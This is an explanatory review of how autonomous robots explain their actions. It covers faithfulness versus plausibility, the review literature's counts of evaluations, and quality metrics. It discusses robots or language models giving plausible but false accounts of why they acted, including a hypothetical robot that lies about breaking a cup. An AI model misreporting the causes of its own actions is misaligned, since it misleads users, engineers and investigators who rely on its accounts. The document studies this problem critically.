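# Natural-language explanations by autonomous robots and the evidence on their quality

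## What a robot explanation is and how it can go wrong

An autonomous robot moves without anyone steering it, using sensor readings and stored instructions. A robot explanation is spoken or on-screen text that describes to a person what the robot did and, usually, why. Hospital delivery carts, warehouse vehicles and home robots work near people who did not program them and who see their movements but not the computation behind those movements. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024) found that researchers have not agreed on what counts as an explanation. Many treat it as the answer to a question.

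In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) describe a person asking a robot for a cold fizzy drink. The robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The person may want to know what it is doing, how a drink from the pantry will end up cold (the robot will add ice), or why it is going there. Sakai and Nagai follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in distinguishing two meanings of "why". One is "how come?", meaning what led to the action, and the robot might answer "Your younger brother drank it this morning". The other is "what for?", meaning the action's purpose, perhaps to have a cold drink ready when the person goes out later.

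An answer like this can be pleasant to read and persuasive but still name something that played no part in the robot's decision. Whether anyone can detect this depends largely on the components of the robot's software.

### The parts of a controller

The controller is the software that decides what the robot does. In a modular robot, it consists of separate programs that exchange messages. *The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example, Navigation2, an open-source system tested on robots that drove more than 37 miles among students on a campus. Perception programs detect obstacles from laser and depth-camera readings, and a localisation program estimates where the robot is on a stored map. Their outputs go into a costmap, a grid over the floor in which each cell holds a number for how risky it is to drive there. A global planner searches the grid for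 a route, and a lower-level program, which roboticists also call the "controller", turns the route into wheel commands.

The planner's only information about the corridor is the costmap, and the route it rates best may not be the one a bystander would choose. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023) reviews one planner that counts a move to a neighbouring cell as d × (1 + w × c / c_max), where d is the distance, c the cell's risk value, c_max the highest possible value and w a weight that the developer sets. If w is 2, a metre through cells at half the maximum risk counts as two metres of empty floor. Navigation2's default planner, which is a different one, deliberately gives paths about 5% longer to keep farther from obstacles. "I took the shortest way" would be a natural explanation from a robot using such a planner, but it would often be false.

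A robot may also have a task planner and a behaviour tree above navigation. The planner decides the order of the jobs. The behaviour tree is a branching structure of conditions and actions that the robot runs through repeatedly, perhaps ten times a second, to choose its next step. Each run sends a signal, called a tick, down from the root. A node that receives the tick returns success, failure or "running", and these results determine which branch gets the next tick.

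The programs also record their messages in a time-stamped log, which is an obvious source for an explanation but an awkward one to use. Han, Norton and colleagues point out in *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) that software logs are unstructured and don't link related entries. Logs also grow quickly. One research robot produced 0.1 gigabytes a minute, and five times that at its peaks, so a store of fixed size soon overwrites its oldest entries. Even a complete log needs interpreting. The documentation of Nav2, the current name for Navigation2, lists a condition named IsBatteryLow that returns success when the battery is low. In the tree that *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) describes, the battery condition returns success when the level is above 30%. "Success" therefore has opposite meanings in the two logs, and a program that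 turns logs into sentences has to identify which tree each log came from.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single neural network, not divided into separate modules, that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. Training sets its numerical weights, and a person can't read any of them as a rule, even if the robot behaves as though it followed one. Its log can hold the input images and output commands, which are a good basis for saying what happened but a poor one for saying why. Sakai and Nagai note a related limit for agents trained by reward: someone can display which action the policy takes in which state, but the only reason available is that the action should maximise the total reward.

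### A robot turns back in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot is taking a parcel to room 214. Halfway along a corridor, it reaches a person standing there, then turns round and drives away. It turned back because its battery had just dropped to 19%, and a rule in its behaviour tree sends it to its dock when the battery falls below 20%. But anyone watching would say that it turned back because of the person.

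The rule comes from the textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), which describes a tree with two branches under a sequence node. The first branch guarantees the power supply, and the second does everything else, including deliveries. The sequence node ticks the second branch only if the first returns success. Away from the dock, the power branch returns success as long as the battery is above 20%. At 20% or less, it returns "running" and drives the robot home, so the second branch gets no tick. Once docked, the robot stays until the battery is full. The threshold also leaves a margin. In the book's model, the robot is never more than 100 units from the dock and uses a tenth of a percentage point of charge per unit on the way home, so the longest trip uses 10 points and leaves about 10.

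The book proves that this robot never runs out of charge, whatever the second branch contains, as long as no single step changes its position or charge by too much. The second branch could therefore contain a learned policy. Anyone could then look up why the robot retreated, but there might be no way to look up why it approached the person as it did.

Blaming the person is a reasonable mistake, because robots do react to people. When Navigation2 cannot find a path, its standard behavior tree first clears old obstacles from the costmap. If that fails, it spins the robot and then waits for anything moving to get out of the way. Few bystanders know that these steps don't include abandoning the delivery and returning to the dock.

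### Four kinds of explanation

In a descriptive explanation, the robot reports what it did, such as "I drove towards room 214, turned round in the east corridor and went to my dock." Han and colleagues would call this a summary and reserve "explanation" for texts that give insight into why the robot acted as it did. The distinction is useful, but a bare description can also mislead readers about causes. If it mentions that a person was standing in the corridor, most readers will infer that the robot turned round because of that person.

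A causal explanation, such as "I turned back because my battery reading fell below 20%", gives the cause of the behaviour and answers "how come?". An answer to "what for?" gives its purpose, such as "to reach my dock before the battery ran out". A planner that searches for actions to reach a goal stores that goal, but the behaviour tree contains only a threshold, which an engineer chose with the purpose in mind. The "what for" answer is therefore true of the behaviour tree's design, but it doesn't describe anything the robot computed in the corridor.

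A contrastive explanation gives the reason a robot did one thing rather than another, so the answer depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind. Asked why it went to the dock rather than wait for the person to move, the robot might answer, "Because my battery was below 20%, and charging comes before delivery." Asked why it turned back there rather than at the lift a minute earlier, it might answer, "Because at the lift my battery was still at 20.2%." Someone who asks only "Why did you turn back?" could mean either, and the robot has to guess.

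A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the robot to act otherwise: "With the battery at 50%, I would have waited for the person and then gone on to room 214." An explanation of what would not have changed the robot's action is just as informative: "If the corridor had been empty, I would still have turned back." An engineer can test these claims, for example by charging the battery to 50%, putting a person back in the corridor and watching what the robot does. The claims hold only for the situation they describe. At the dock, the robot would stay put with the battery at 50%, because the rule there requires a full charge.

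### Four qualities that come apart

Fluency is how well a text reads, whatever its content. "I turned back because the parcel was afraid" is fluent but unconvincing. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to the person receiving it. "A person was in my way, so I turned back to let them through" is plausible, particularly to somebody who saw the event, but it gives the wrong cause.

Faithfulness is how far an explanation states what in the controller actually produced the behaviour. The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility comes from work on language software. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguished how convincing an interpretation is from how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. "Power branch running at 0.19, delivery branch not ticked" is faithful but not fluent. "I turned back because my battery was low" is also faithful,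 but it may not be plausible to a visitor who saw the robot meet a person and retreat, and who may take the battery for an excuse. Faithfulness comes in degrees. The battery explanation leaves out the threshold and the priority of charging over delivery, which an engineer might want to know even though a visitor will not.

An explanation is correct if what it says about the world and the event is true. It can be correct without being faithful. Asked why it turned back, the robot might reply, "There was a person in the corridor ahead of me." There was a person there, but that was not why the robot turned back. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) also notes, about systems that answer questions about images, that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct yet unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in another way.

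The reverse case needs a robot with a false belief, where "belief" means only a value that the controller stores and acts on. Suppose that a robot stops in front of an open doorway because its costmap still marks the doorway as blocked from when the door was closed earlier. "I stopped because the door is shut" is faithful, since the stored value did stop the robot, but incorrect, since the door is open. A faulty battery gauge would cause the same problem in the running example. The tree in *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* gets the level from a battery reader at every tick, so its requirements concern the value that the condition reads. A reading of 19% would send the robot home even if the battery were really at 60%.

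Careful wording fixes both sentences. "I stopped because my map marks the doorway as blocked" is both faithful and correct. It is also the version that helps with a repair, because it identifies where the fault is. A system that checked its explanations only against the outside world would discard "the door is shut" as false and lose the best clue to the fault.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to check from outside, and researchers have no agreed measure of it, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes. They rely on indirect tests, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as making different assumptions.

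### Where the text comes from

Some explanations come directly from the robot's decision process. A program can look up which branch of that process was running when the robot turned, fetch the value that the condition had read, and put both into a template, a fixed sentence with gaps for the robot's data, such as "I went to my dock because my battery was at __%." The result may be stiff, and it can be wrong if the programmer attached the wrong sentence to the branch. But somebody can trace the explanation back to the branch and value that made the robot act.

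Other explanations come from a separate system that composes them afterwards. Suppose a language model receives the robot's camera footage, which shows a person but not the battery, and is asked why the robot turned round. The model will very probably write a fluent explanation about the person, even if the robot turned because its battery was low. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* discusses a component of this sort, a text generator trained on human-written explanations, and concludes that plausibility dominates in its output and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

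An explanation can be produced late without harm, as long as the text depends on the decision. For example, a program can compute one a week after the event from a record of what the tree did. A separate writer that receives the tree's records along with the footage has access to the true cause and may well report it, but it may still name the person as the cause instead.

Some designers deliberately separate the explanation from the process that produced the robot's decision. Han and colleagues describe a line of work that offers non-experts a "rationale", which justifies an action in the way a bystander would think about it and is not meant to reveal the underlying algorithm. That may be enough for someone who only wants to get past the robot, as long as nobody later mistakes the rationale for a record of the decision.

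### Who asks

The person in the corridor, a user or a bystander, needs to know in a few ordinary words whether the robot is broken, whether it is coming back and whether to move. An operator who looks after a fleet of such robots has to decide what to do next, and so needs to know that the parcel is undelivered and the robot will be charging for some time. Han and colleagues give two explanations of a robot arm's failure to pick something up. The bystander hears "I could not reach the object", and the expert operator hears "No valid inverse kinematics solution was found", meaning the software found no set of joint angles that would put the hand in the right place. Both sentences describe the same failure at different levels of the task, and both can be faithful.

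Engineers need an explanation they can trace to a component, a value and a line of configuration. Their main finding is often that the controller was using false information, and an explanation that hides this is harmful. An investigator looking into a collision or a complaint also needs evidence that the record is complete and that the account was not made up to fit the outcome. Polished wording does little to provide that evidence. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that where faithfulness has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case.

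### Sakai and Nagai's explainable autonomous robot

An explanation's dependence on its listener is central to Sakai and Nagai's concept of the explainable autonomous robot, which Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues adopt in their review. Such a robot has one mechanism that estimates what the user is thinking and another that presents the robot's own "ideas" in a form the user can easily understand.

Their formal version starts from a planning algorithm that takes a decision-making space Π (the available states and actions, and what each step costs) and a constraint such as optimality, and returns a plan π. The user also has a decision-making space, which the robot can only estimate. When that estimate yields a different plan from the robot's own, the user is likely to be puzzled. An explanation is information ε that, once added to the user's space, makes the user's planning produce the robot's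 plan. Reciting π is not an explanation, because it leaves out why the robot chose that plan. From this they derive four requirements. The robot must have a decision-making space that people can interpret, estimate the user's space, work out which information the user lacks, and put that information into words or pictures.

The definition explains why the same sentence can satisfy an engineer and baffle a visitor, but it is weaker on faithfulness. Sakai and Nagai hold that a robot's internal policy is generally not observable and that the robot has to convert it into an interpretable policy or approximate it. The two policies may be identical for a behaviour tree, but an approximation of a learned policy can differ from what drives the robot. The test for ε is whether the user arrives at the robot's plan, and an explanation that gives a false cause can pass it. For example, a visitor who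 is told that this robot goes home when it meets people will correctly derive that it should have turned back. If π means the whole policy, which covers what the robot would do in every state, the false cause fails the test because a fully charged robot waits when it meets a person. Sakai and Nagai use "plan" and "policy" interchangeably, so their definition does not settle which test applies.

They discuss untrue explanations as an ethical problem. For example, a robot breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains the purchase by saying that the old cup was dirty or that today is the user's birthday. It may really be the user's birthday, but that is not why the robot bought the cup. They expect that most people would be furious to find out. They accept some departures from the actual process, since people simplify for one another all the time. A robot that solved a problem with a complex formula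 might reasonably explain the solution with a drawing.

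## What the systematic reviews counted

In a systematic review, researchers set their search terms, selection rules and data fields in advance and report them, so that others can repeat the search or dispute a step. Such a review can show how many research teams tested their robots' explanations and roughly what they tested, but not whether a robot gave the true reason for its actions. Several groups have counted this since 2019 for robots, software agents and automated vehicles. Their figures differ a good deal, mostly because the groups counted different things.

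### From 803 search results to 22 papers

Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues, whose review focuses most closely on robots, asked which methods researchers have proposed for generating explanations. Their secondary questions covered the format and type of explanations, the areas in which robots use them, and whether there are standard ways to judge their quality. Before searching, they picked eight papers they already knew, partly from their own earlier work and partly on the advice of other researchers. They drew keywords from these papers and also used them to test the search, which had to find at least 70% of them.

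Five databases (ACM, IEEE, Web of Science, Scopus and Springer Link) returned 803 results. The team kept only computer science papers from 2015 onwards, in English or Spanish, from journals or conferences, with the search terms in the title, abstract or keywords. That left 129 papers, including six of the eight known papers, which was enough to pass the test. The team added all eight, making 137 entries, and deleted 26 duplicates, which left 111. It excluded 73 of those based on their titles and abstracts. Of the remaining 38, one was another duplicate and eight failed the criteria on a full reading, so 29 went on to the last stage.

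The team scored each paper on ten questions, giving one point for "yes", half a point for "partially" and nothing for "no". The questions included whether the paper's goals are clear, whether it defines its method of generating explanations and whether it includes any of those explanations. The team excluded the seven papers that scored 7 points or less. The other 22 scored between 7.5 and 9.5.

Two of the seven rejected papers were among the eight preselected ones. Sakai and Nagai's survey scored 5 points, and a paper on explaining the decisions of AI planners scored 3.5, the lowest of all. The selection rules exclude surveys, but Sakai and Nagai's was still scored because a separate rule required scoring every preselected paper.

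### What the 22 papers explain, and how

Most of the robots in these papers explain themselves in words. Of the 22 papers, 14 use text alone, three use images, two use numbers and three mix formats (these and the other combined counts below are added up from the review's tables). Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues write that nearly all the explanations are textual, which is too strong, because only 17 papers use text even if every mixed format includes it.

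The reviewers also describe causal explanations as the second most popular type, behind descriptive ones, but their table lists nine papers for each and four for contrastive explanations. The boundary between descriptive and causal explanations is not obvious. Two papers from the reviewers' own research group both start from robot logs. The reviewers classify the one that passes the logs to a language model as descriptive, and the one that analyses them without a language model as causal. The form the team used to plan its data collection does not list these types, so a reader cannot tell how the reviewers chose between them.

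Robots explain navigation most often, in 16 of the 22 papers. Manipulation and decision-making appear in eight each, perception in three and interaction with people in one. (The counts add up to more than 22 because many papers involve several skills.) The delivery robot in the corridor is therefore close to typical, while the robot that stops because its map wrongly marks a doorway as blocked is less so, insofar as the fault lies in perception.

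In 16 papers, the robot explains itself when someone asks it a question. The search probably raised that number somewhat, because for three of the five databases a paper had to contain one of four phrases, including "answering questions". In half of the papers, the robot produces explanations in real time. In four of the other 11, it explains itself before it acts, so the explanation states a plan or an expectation and cannot be a record of what produced the behaviour.

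Eighteen papers report experiments only in simulation, three only on a physical robot, and one on both. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that limited space and equipment, and the pandemic, contributed to the reliance on simulation. Simulation helps researchers test causes because they can rerun the same episode with a single value changed, such as the battery level. But a simulated battery gauge misreads only if somebody programs it to, so researchers can easily leave out cases in which a robot acts on a false belief.

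Eleven of the 22 papers propose a way to evaluate their explanations, with measures ranging from response time and word count to users' ratings of credibility. The eleven papers are unevenly spread, as the recount below shows.

| Group of papers in the review | Papers | Propose an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | 11 |
| Text alone | 14 | 6 |
| Text alone, descriptive | 7 | 2 |
| Text alone, causal | 4 | 1 |
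| Text alone, contrastive | 3 | 3 |
| Images, numbers or mixed formats | 8 | 5 |
| Physical robot used | 4 | 1 |

Papers that use text alone propose an evaluation less often than papers that use other formats (43% against 63%), though one or two papers would close the gap. Faithfulness matters most for the causal texts, because they are meant to state what caused the behaviour, but only one in four of those papers proposes a way to evaluate them. Only one paper has both a physical robot and a proposed evaluation, and it replays the robot's past behaviour visually, so no paper in the sample proposes an evaluation of text-only explanations from a physical robot. This may be chance, since only four papers have a physical robot, but that combination is the closest to a delivery robot that answers a visitor.

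### How firm the figure of one half is

The figure comes from a yes-or-no field on the data form, which records whether a paper proposes a method for evaluating explanations. In their conclusions, Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues restate it as a finding that half of the papers do not assess the quality of their explanations. The two claims differ, because researchers can propose a measure without using it.

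The quality score raises the share of included papers that propose an evaluation. One of its ten questions is whether the paper establishes any method for evaluating its explanations, which is almost exactly what the review later counts. Another is whether the paper reports an experiment to evaluate the proposed method. A paper with neither loses two points and is excluded if it loses more than another half point. The scores of the included papers fit this explanation, since those that propose an evaluation average 8.5 and the others 7.7, and every paper above 8.0 proposes one.

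How much difference this made depends on how many of the seven papers that the team rejected for quality proposed an evaluation. If none did, the share before the rejections was 11 of 29, or 38%. If all did, it was 18 of 29, or 62%. The lower end is more likely, given what earned a paper points for quality.

The preselected papers, by contrast, lower the share that propose an evaluation. Six of them reached the final 22, and five of those six propose none. Without the six, the share would be 10 of 16, or 63%. Removing all six overcorrects, though, because the search found six of the original eight by itself, so at least four of the six in the final sample would have been in the results anyway. The preselection also doesn't look like favouritism, since two of the six are log papers by the reviewers' own group, and the team recorded both as having no evaluation. "About half" is a fair summary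 of this sample, but it isn't accurate to the nearest ten percentage points.

It is more doubtful whether the sample represents the field, because researchers don't agree on what to call the subject. None of the review's search strings contains the word "transparency". Yet *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* (2023), by researchers at LMU Munich, found that 36 of its 71 papers used that word, more than used any other term. The León search could easily have missed work by a team that built a robot able to explain itself and called it "transparent". Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues say that one earlier project, in which a robot put its behaviour into words, is worth knowing about, although it is not in their sample.

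The sample is also old for a field whose method of writing explanations has changed. The newest papers date from 2023, and only one of the 22 uses a large language model, which can write fluently about almost any log it receives. The robots in the review produced their sentences mostly from templates, planners and knowledge bases, so the counts offer little guidance on whether teams that use language models test their output more or less often.

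The review's data form has no field for whether an explanation matched what the controller had done, which is the most important gap for the question of faithfulness. The review lists "accuracy" as a metric, next to effectiveness and similarity, but doesn't define it. It codes "yes" both for a study in which users rate an explanation as credible and for one in which an engineer compares the explanation with the branch that was running. On the review's coding, at most eleven papers could therefore have proposed a test of faithfulness, and the real number may be far smaller.

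### An earlier count, and the nearest thing to faithfulness

Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, had already counted evaluations in a broader field. They studied what an agent's ability to explain itself involves, using nine questions that ranged from the year of publication to the method of evaluation. They collected 303 papers and kept 62, all published between 2008 and 2018. Besides robots, these cover characters in computer games, film and music recommenders and a virtual firefighting trainer. An explanation had to be a deliberate act of communication, but it did not have to use words, so robots that signal with coloured lights counted. Text was still the most common form, at 47%.

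Of these studies, 59% (about 37 papers) tested their explanations with users, 9% (about 6) used a computed measure and 32% (about 20) had no evaluation. Anjomshoae and colleagues say the user studies were concerned with usefulness and naturalness, often in fairly simple scenarios. An explanation can be useful and natural without being true of the robot. Direct comparisons of explanations with the robot's program are more likely to be among the papers with computed measures, but Anjomshoae and colleagues say only that researchers devised these measures for their own explanation problems.

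At least two reviewers also graded each paper on four points. They rated the motivation good in 40 of the 62 papers and poor in two. They rated the results good in 12, arguable in 23 and poor in 27, partly because many papers reported no evaluation. Only nine papers discussed their limitations well. Anjomshoae and colleagues kept the weak papers in their sample, whereas Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues removed theirs, so the earlier review, by Anjomshoae and colleagues, gives a fuller picture of ordinary practice in its period.

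It also contains a classification that comes close to measuring faithfulness. The largest group, 26 papers, bases explanations on the reasoning that led to the decision. Another ten trace that reasoning in more detail, nine list the operations the system carried out, and 13 aim to teach people something the agent has learned. Only four offer "post-hoc" explanations, which need not follow the actual reasoning. By this count, unfaithful explanations would seem to be a minor problem.

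There are two reasons to doubt that. First, a literature reviewer can sort papers only by what their authors describe, and a design that draws on the agent's reasoning can still produce a wrong explanation. Second, 22 of the 62 papers did not state the platform or architecture behind their explanations, so a reader would have had trouble verifying where the text came from. The review counted how many teams intended to report the agent's reasoning but did not count how many succeeded.

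Sado, Loo and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots*, a broader review of papers from 2016 to 2020. They call an explanation transparent if it shows every step of the reasoning, and post-hoc if it need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. Their standard for transparency is demanding, since every step from sensor input to final output should be observable and easy to interpret. A behaviour tree could meet this standard, but a learned policy would not. Transparency too is a property of the system's design, and although it makes it possible to check the sentences the robot produces, someone still has to check them.

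### Trust and understanding

Researchers who evaluate explanations often ask about trust. In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2021) examined how robots and virtual agents with bodies make themselves understood, and with what effect. They searched one database, Scopus, for papers from 2009 to 2019 and reduced 263 results to 32. The two main authors judged every paper independently and discussed their disagreements. Twelve of the papers present text on a screen and five use speech. The others use movement, images or lights, or do not specify the form, and some combine several.

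Wallkötter and colleagues sorted the effects under three headings. Trust covers a user's willingness to go along with the robot and confidence in its workings. Robustness means avoiding failures in the interaction, and efficiency means finishing the task quickly. Their table contains no negative results. For trust, nine results were positive, one was not statistically significant, and eight came from papers that ran no statistical test. For robustness, ten were positive, one was non-significant, and three were untested. Efficiency had the weakest results, with three positive, four non-significant, and two untested.

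From this they conclude that explainability clearly helps virtual agents gain trust, with some support for physical ones. The support is thinner for written explanations. Nine of the twelve papers with on-screen text are listed under trust (counted from two of the review's tables). Three of these found a positive effect, one found no significant effect and five ran no test. It is also a little suspicious that such varied experiments produced no negative results. Explanations may rarely do harm, or researchers may seldom publish the cases in which they do.

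Even a well-established gain in trust would not show that the explanations are faithful. The studies mostly measure trust with questionnaires, many of them homemade, and a plausible but false explanation may well earn more trust than a faithful one. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review of work on self-driving vehicles, describes the better aim of helping users match their trust to what the vehicle can do. By that standard, an explanation that raises trust in an unreliable robot has failed, although a table of positive and negative effects would list it as a success.

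Understanding is closer to the purpose of an explanation, but many studies don't measure it. *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* reviews how researchers make robots understandable to people in the same place. The Munich team searched the ACM and IEEE libraries, found 1,126 publications and kept 71. Only 24 of these measured whether people understood the robot. The paper gives this share as 33.8% in its results but 32.4% in its discussion, which would be 23 papers. The choice of denominator matters more, because 20 of the 71 were surveys or design concepts with no user study. Without them, the share is 24 of 51, or 47% (calculated here).

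Most of the questionnaire items in these studies begin with "I understand" or something similar. A person can agree with such a statement after hearing a false explanation, and probably will if the explanation is clear. The Munich team still has a good argument for asking, because one of the papers it reviewed, by Kim and Hinds, found that participants understood a robot less well when it explained itself. Without a measurement, the researchers would presumably have assumed the opposite.

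The team also looked for a link between the form of explanation and whether a paper measured understanding. For text the correlation was −0.35, meaning that researchers who used text were less likely to measure understanding. The team does not consider this noteworthy, and the calculation is hard to follow. For signals by touch, they report 0.70, but only six papers used touch. If 24 of 71 papers measured understanding and both variables were coded as yes or no, the correlation for touch could not exceed about 0.43, even if all six papers were among the 24. The coefficients must rest on a different set of papers or a different coding, and they are a poor basis for any claim about text.

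The Munich team excluded papers about developing transparent algorithms because they were interested in how robots convey information to people. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed much of the work that might have tested faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the underlying algorithm. A low count of such comparisons in their sample would therefore be weak evidence of how common they are in robotics as a whole.

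*Measuring User Understanding in Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Gebelli, Pramanick and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review devoted to the measurement of understanding. A related study, *Dynamics of mental models* (2025), separates two things that researchers measure as understanding: subjective understanding, which is what users report about themselves, and objective understanding, which is how accurate their mental model of the robot is. Gebellí and Lemaignan (2025) explain that a mental model is an internal picture people form of the robot, which helps them predict its decisions.

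In the corridor example, a visitor who thinks the robot turned back because of the person may report perfect understanding, yet wrongly predict that it would also turn back with a full battery. An objective test with a well-chosen case can therefore reveal a false explanation when a questionnaire would not. But the test measures the visitor's understanding, and a visitor could also answer wrongly because a faithful explanation was confusing.

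### Explanations in automated vehicles

Automated vehicles are also robots, and the literature on them is large enough to have its own reviews. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) asked why, what and how such vehicles should explain. They searched Google Scholar for publications from 2018 to 2023 and kept 135 of 169 papers. They chose a state-of-the-art review over a systematic one because it let them include preprints and technical reports and did not require formal quality scores. They still report how they searched for and selected papers, and their counts are as informative as some of those above.

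Only 67 of the 135 papers specify whom their explanations are for. Drivers are the audience in 32 papers, pedestrians in 16, passengers in eight, drivers and passengers together in seven, and other vehicles in four. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues judge that the other 68 are mainly for technical users who want to know how a model behaves, but quality is hard to assess without a stated audience.

Tekkesinoglu and colleagues also distinguish two approaches, which are evaluated differently. Researchers who write for ordinary users simplify their explanations and usually test them on people in virtual or simulated settings. Those who write for experts explain sensor data and algorithms and evaluate the explanations with quantitative metrics. If the division is this strict, the explanations that passengers read are tested for how people respond to them, but not for whether they are faithful to the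 model. Any comparisons with the model are made on output that passengers don't see. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues expect that many situations will need both approaches.

Their review also includes relatively few explanations of the stages between perception and control. Most concern perception, such as which objects the vehicle detected, or control, such as why it braked. By a recount of the review's table, 16 papers deal with planning, which is what a passenger is asking about with "why this way?", and two deal with localisation.

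*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review from Queensland University of Technology, covers publications up to April 2024 and includes 59 of 266 articles. It focuses on users' trust, acceptance and awareness of the situation. It concludes that explanations of a vehicle's reasoning work better than descriptions of its actions, and recommends giving them before the vehicle acts, although the best timing needs more study. This gives designers a reason to offer causes as well as descriptions. It also makes getting the cause wrong more serious, because "I am slowing down for the cyclist" will reassure a passenger even if the cyclist had nothing to do with it. The review calls for validation under real driving conditions.

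### Why the percentages do not form a trend

Up to 2018, 68% of papers had some evaluation, and in the sample that runs to 2023, half did. These figures don't establish a decline, because the two teams asked different questions about different papers.

| Review | Papers and period | Question about quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anjomshoae and colleagues | 62, on agents and robots, 2008–2018 | Did the paper evaluate its explanations? | 59% with users, 9% by computed measure, 32% not at all |
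| Wallkötter and colleagues | 32, on agents with bodies, 2009–2019 | What effect did explaining have? | Trust: 9 positive, 1 not significant, 8 untested |
| *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* | 71, on robots near people, no limit on years | Did the paper measure understanding? | 24 did |
| Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues | 22, on robots, search from 2015, newest paper 2023 | Did the paper propose an evaluation? | 11 did |
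| Tekkesinoglu and colleagues | 135, on vehicles, 2018–2023 | Did the paper name its audience? | 67 did |

Anjomshoae and colleagues included recommender systems and game characters, which are far cheaper to test with users than robots are. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues required each paper to implement a way of generating explanations, and such engineering papers may not go on to evaluate the system once it runs. Twenty-two papers is also a small sample. If it were random, which it is not, a share of one half would be compatible with a share of about 31% to 69% across the field (calculated 95% interval), a range that includes the older figure of 68%.

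The reviews' samples also overlap, and the shared papers show how much a result depends on the question asked. A 2018 paper by Gong and Zhang, on robots that signal their intentions by explaining them, is in three of the reviews. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues gave it 8.5 points and recorded that it proposes an evaluation, while Wallkötter and colleagues list it under trust, among the papers with no statistical test. These entries can both be right. Anjomshoae and colleagues calculated their percentages from 62 papers, including the planner paper that scored 3.5, the lowest mark in the León review.

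Later papers can also change what a figure means when they repeat it. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) cites two figures from Anjomshoae and colleagues, describing the 59% as "informal" user studies and the 9% as "thorough" evaluations with well-defined metrics. In the original paper, the 59% are user studies of any standard and the 9% are evaluations by computed measures, and neither is ranked above the other. Anjomshoae and colleagues thought researchers might have chosen computed measures because they lacked the time or the participants for a user study.

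## How explanation quality is measured

*A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* (Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods for evaluating a robot's explanations by whether they examine an explanation's content, its effect on the user, its faithfulness or its timing.

An invented case can be used to test each method on a false explanation. Suppose engineers give the delivery robot a second rule besides the one about its battery. If a person blocks its way for 30 seconds, it gives up the delivery and drives home. In one month, it turns back 20 times with a person in view. In 12 of those cases, the person is blocking its way. In the other 8, the person is standing to one side, and the robot turns back because its battery has fallen below 20%. A text generator that receives only the camera images writes the same sentence every time: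 "I turned back because of the person in the corridor." This explanation is correct in 12 of the 20 cases, or 60%.

### Ratings and scores for content

The easiest way to judge an explanation's content is to have researchers rate it, without involving users. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) provide a "goodness" checklist for this in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, with items such as whether the explanation is detailed and complete enough. They want independent judges to fill it in, since the people who built a system are likely to think well of it. Even so, Wachowiak and colleagues expect the checklist to give only a crude approximation of the explanation's real quality.

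Other researchers compute a score. In *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rosenfeld proposes objective metrics, partly because user studies without them may suffer from confirmation bias. One metric deducts points for every rule in an explanation, another deducts points for every input feature the model uses, and a third measures whether the explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. Two laboratories can reproduce such a score exactly, but the decision to reward short explanations is still a human judgment. Wachowiak and colleagues cite experiments by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations that named several causes. The generator that always blames the person would score very well on the first and third metrics because it gives one short reason that never changes.

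Most researchers ask users instead. Hoffman and colleagues' scale measures explanation satisfaction, which they define as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. Users rate statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail", and others about completeness, usefulness and knowing when to trust the system. To choose the statements, the team asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers to mark each of nine candidates as essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, and the team dropped it.

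The team then checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The gap is large, but with eight raters the team could call it only marginally significant. (The printed F = 0.455 does not fit the printed p < 0.08, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) The bad versions combined sparse content, irrelevant details and errors, so the volunteers may have marked them down for being thin without noticing the errors. The test included no explanation that was full, clear and false, which is the kind that matters most here.

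Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues later published a revised set of measures in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). Robotics researchers now use the scale too. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants rated seven items adapted from it on a five-point scale after each trial, along with 14 items about trust.

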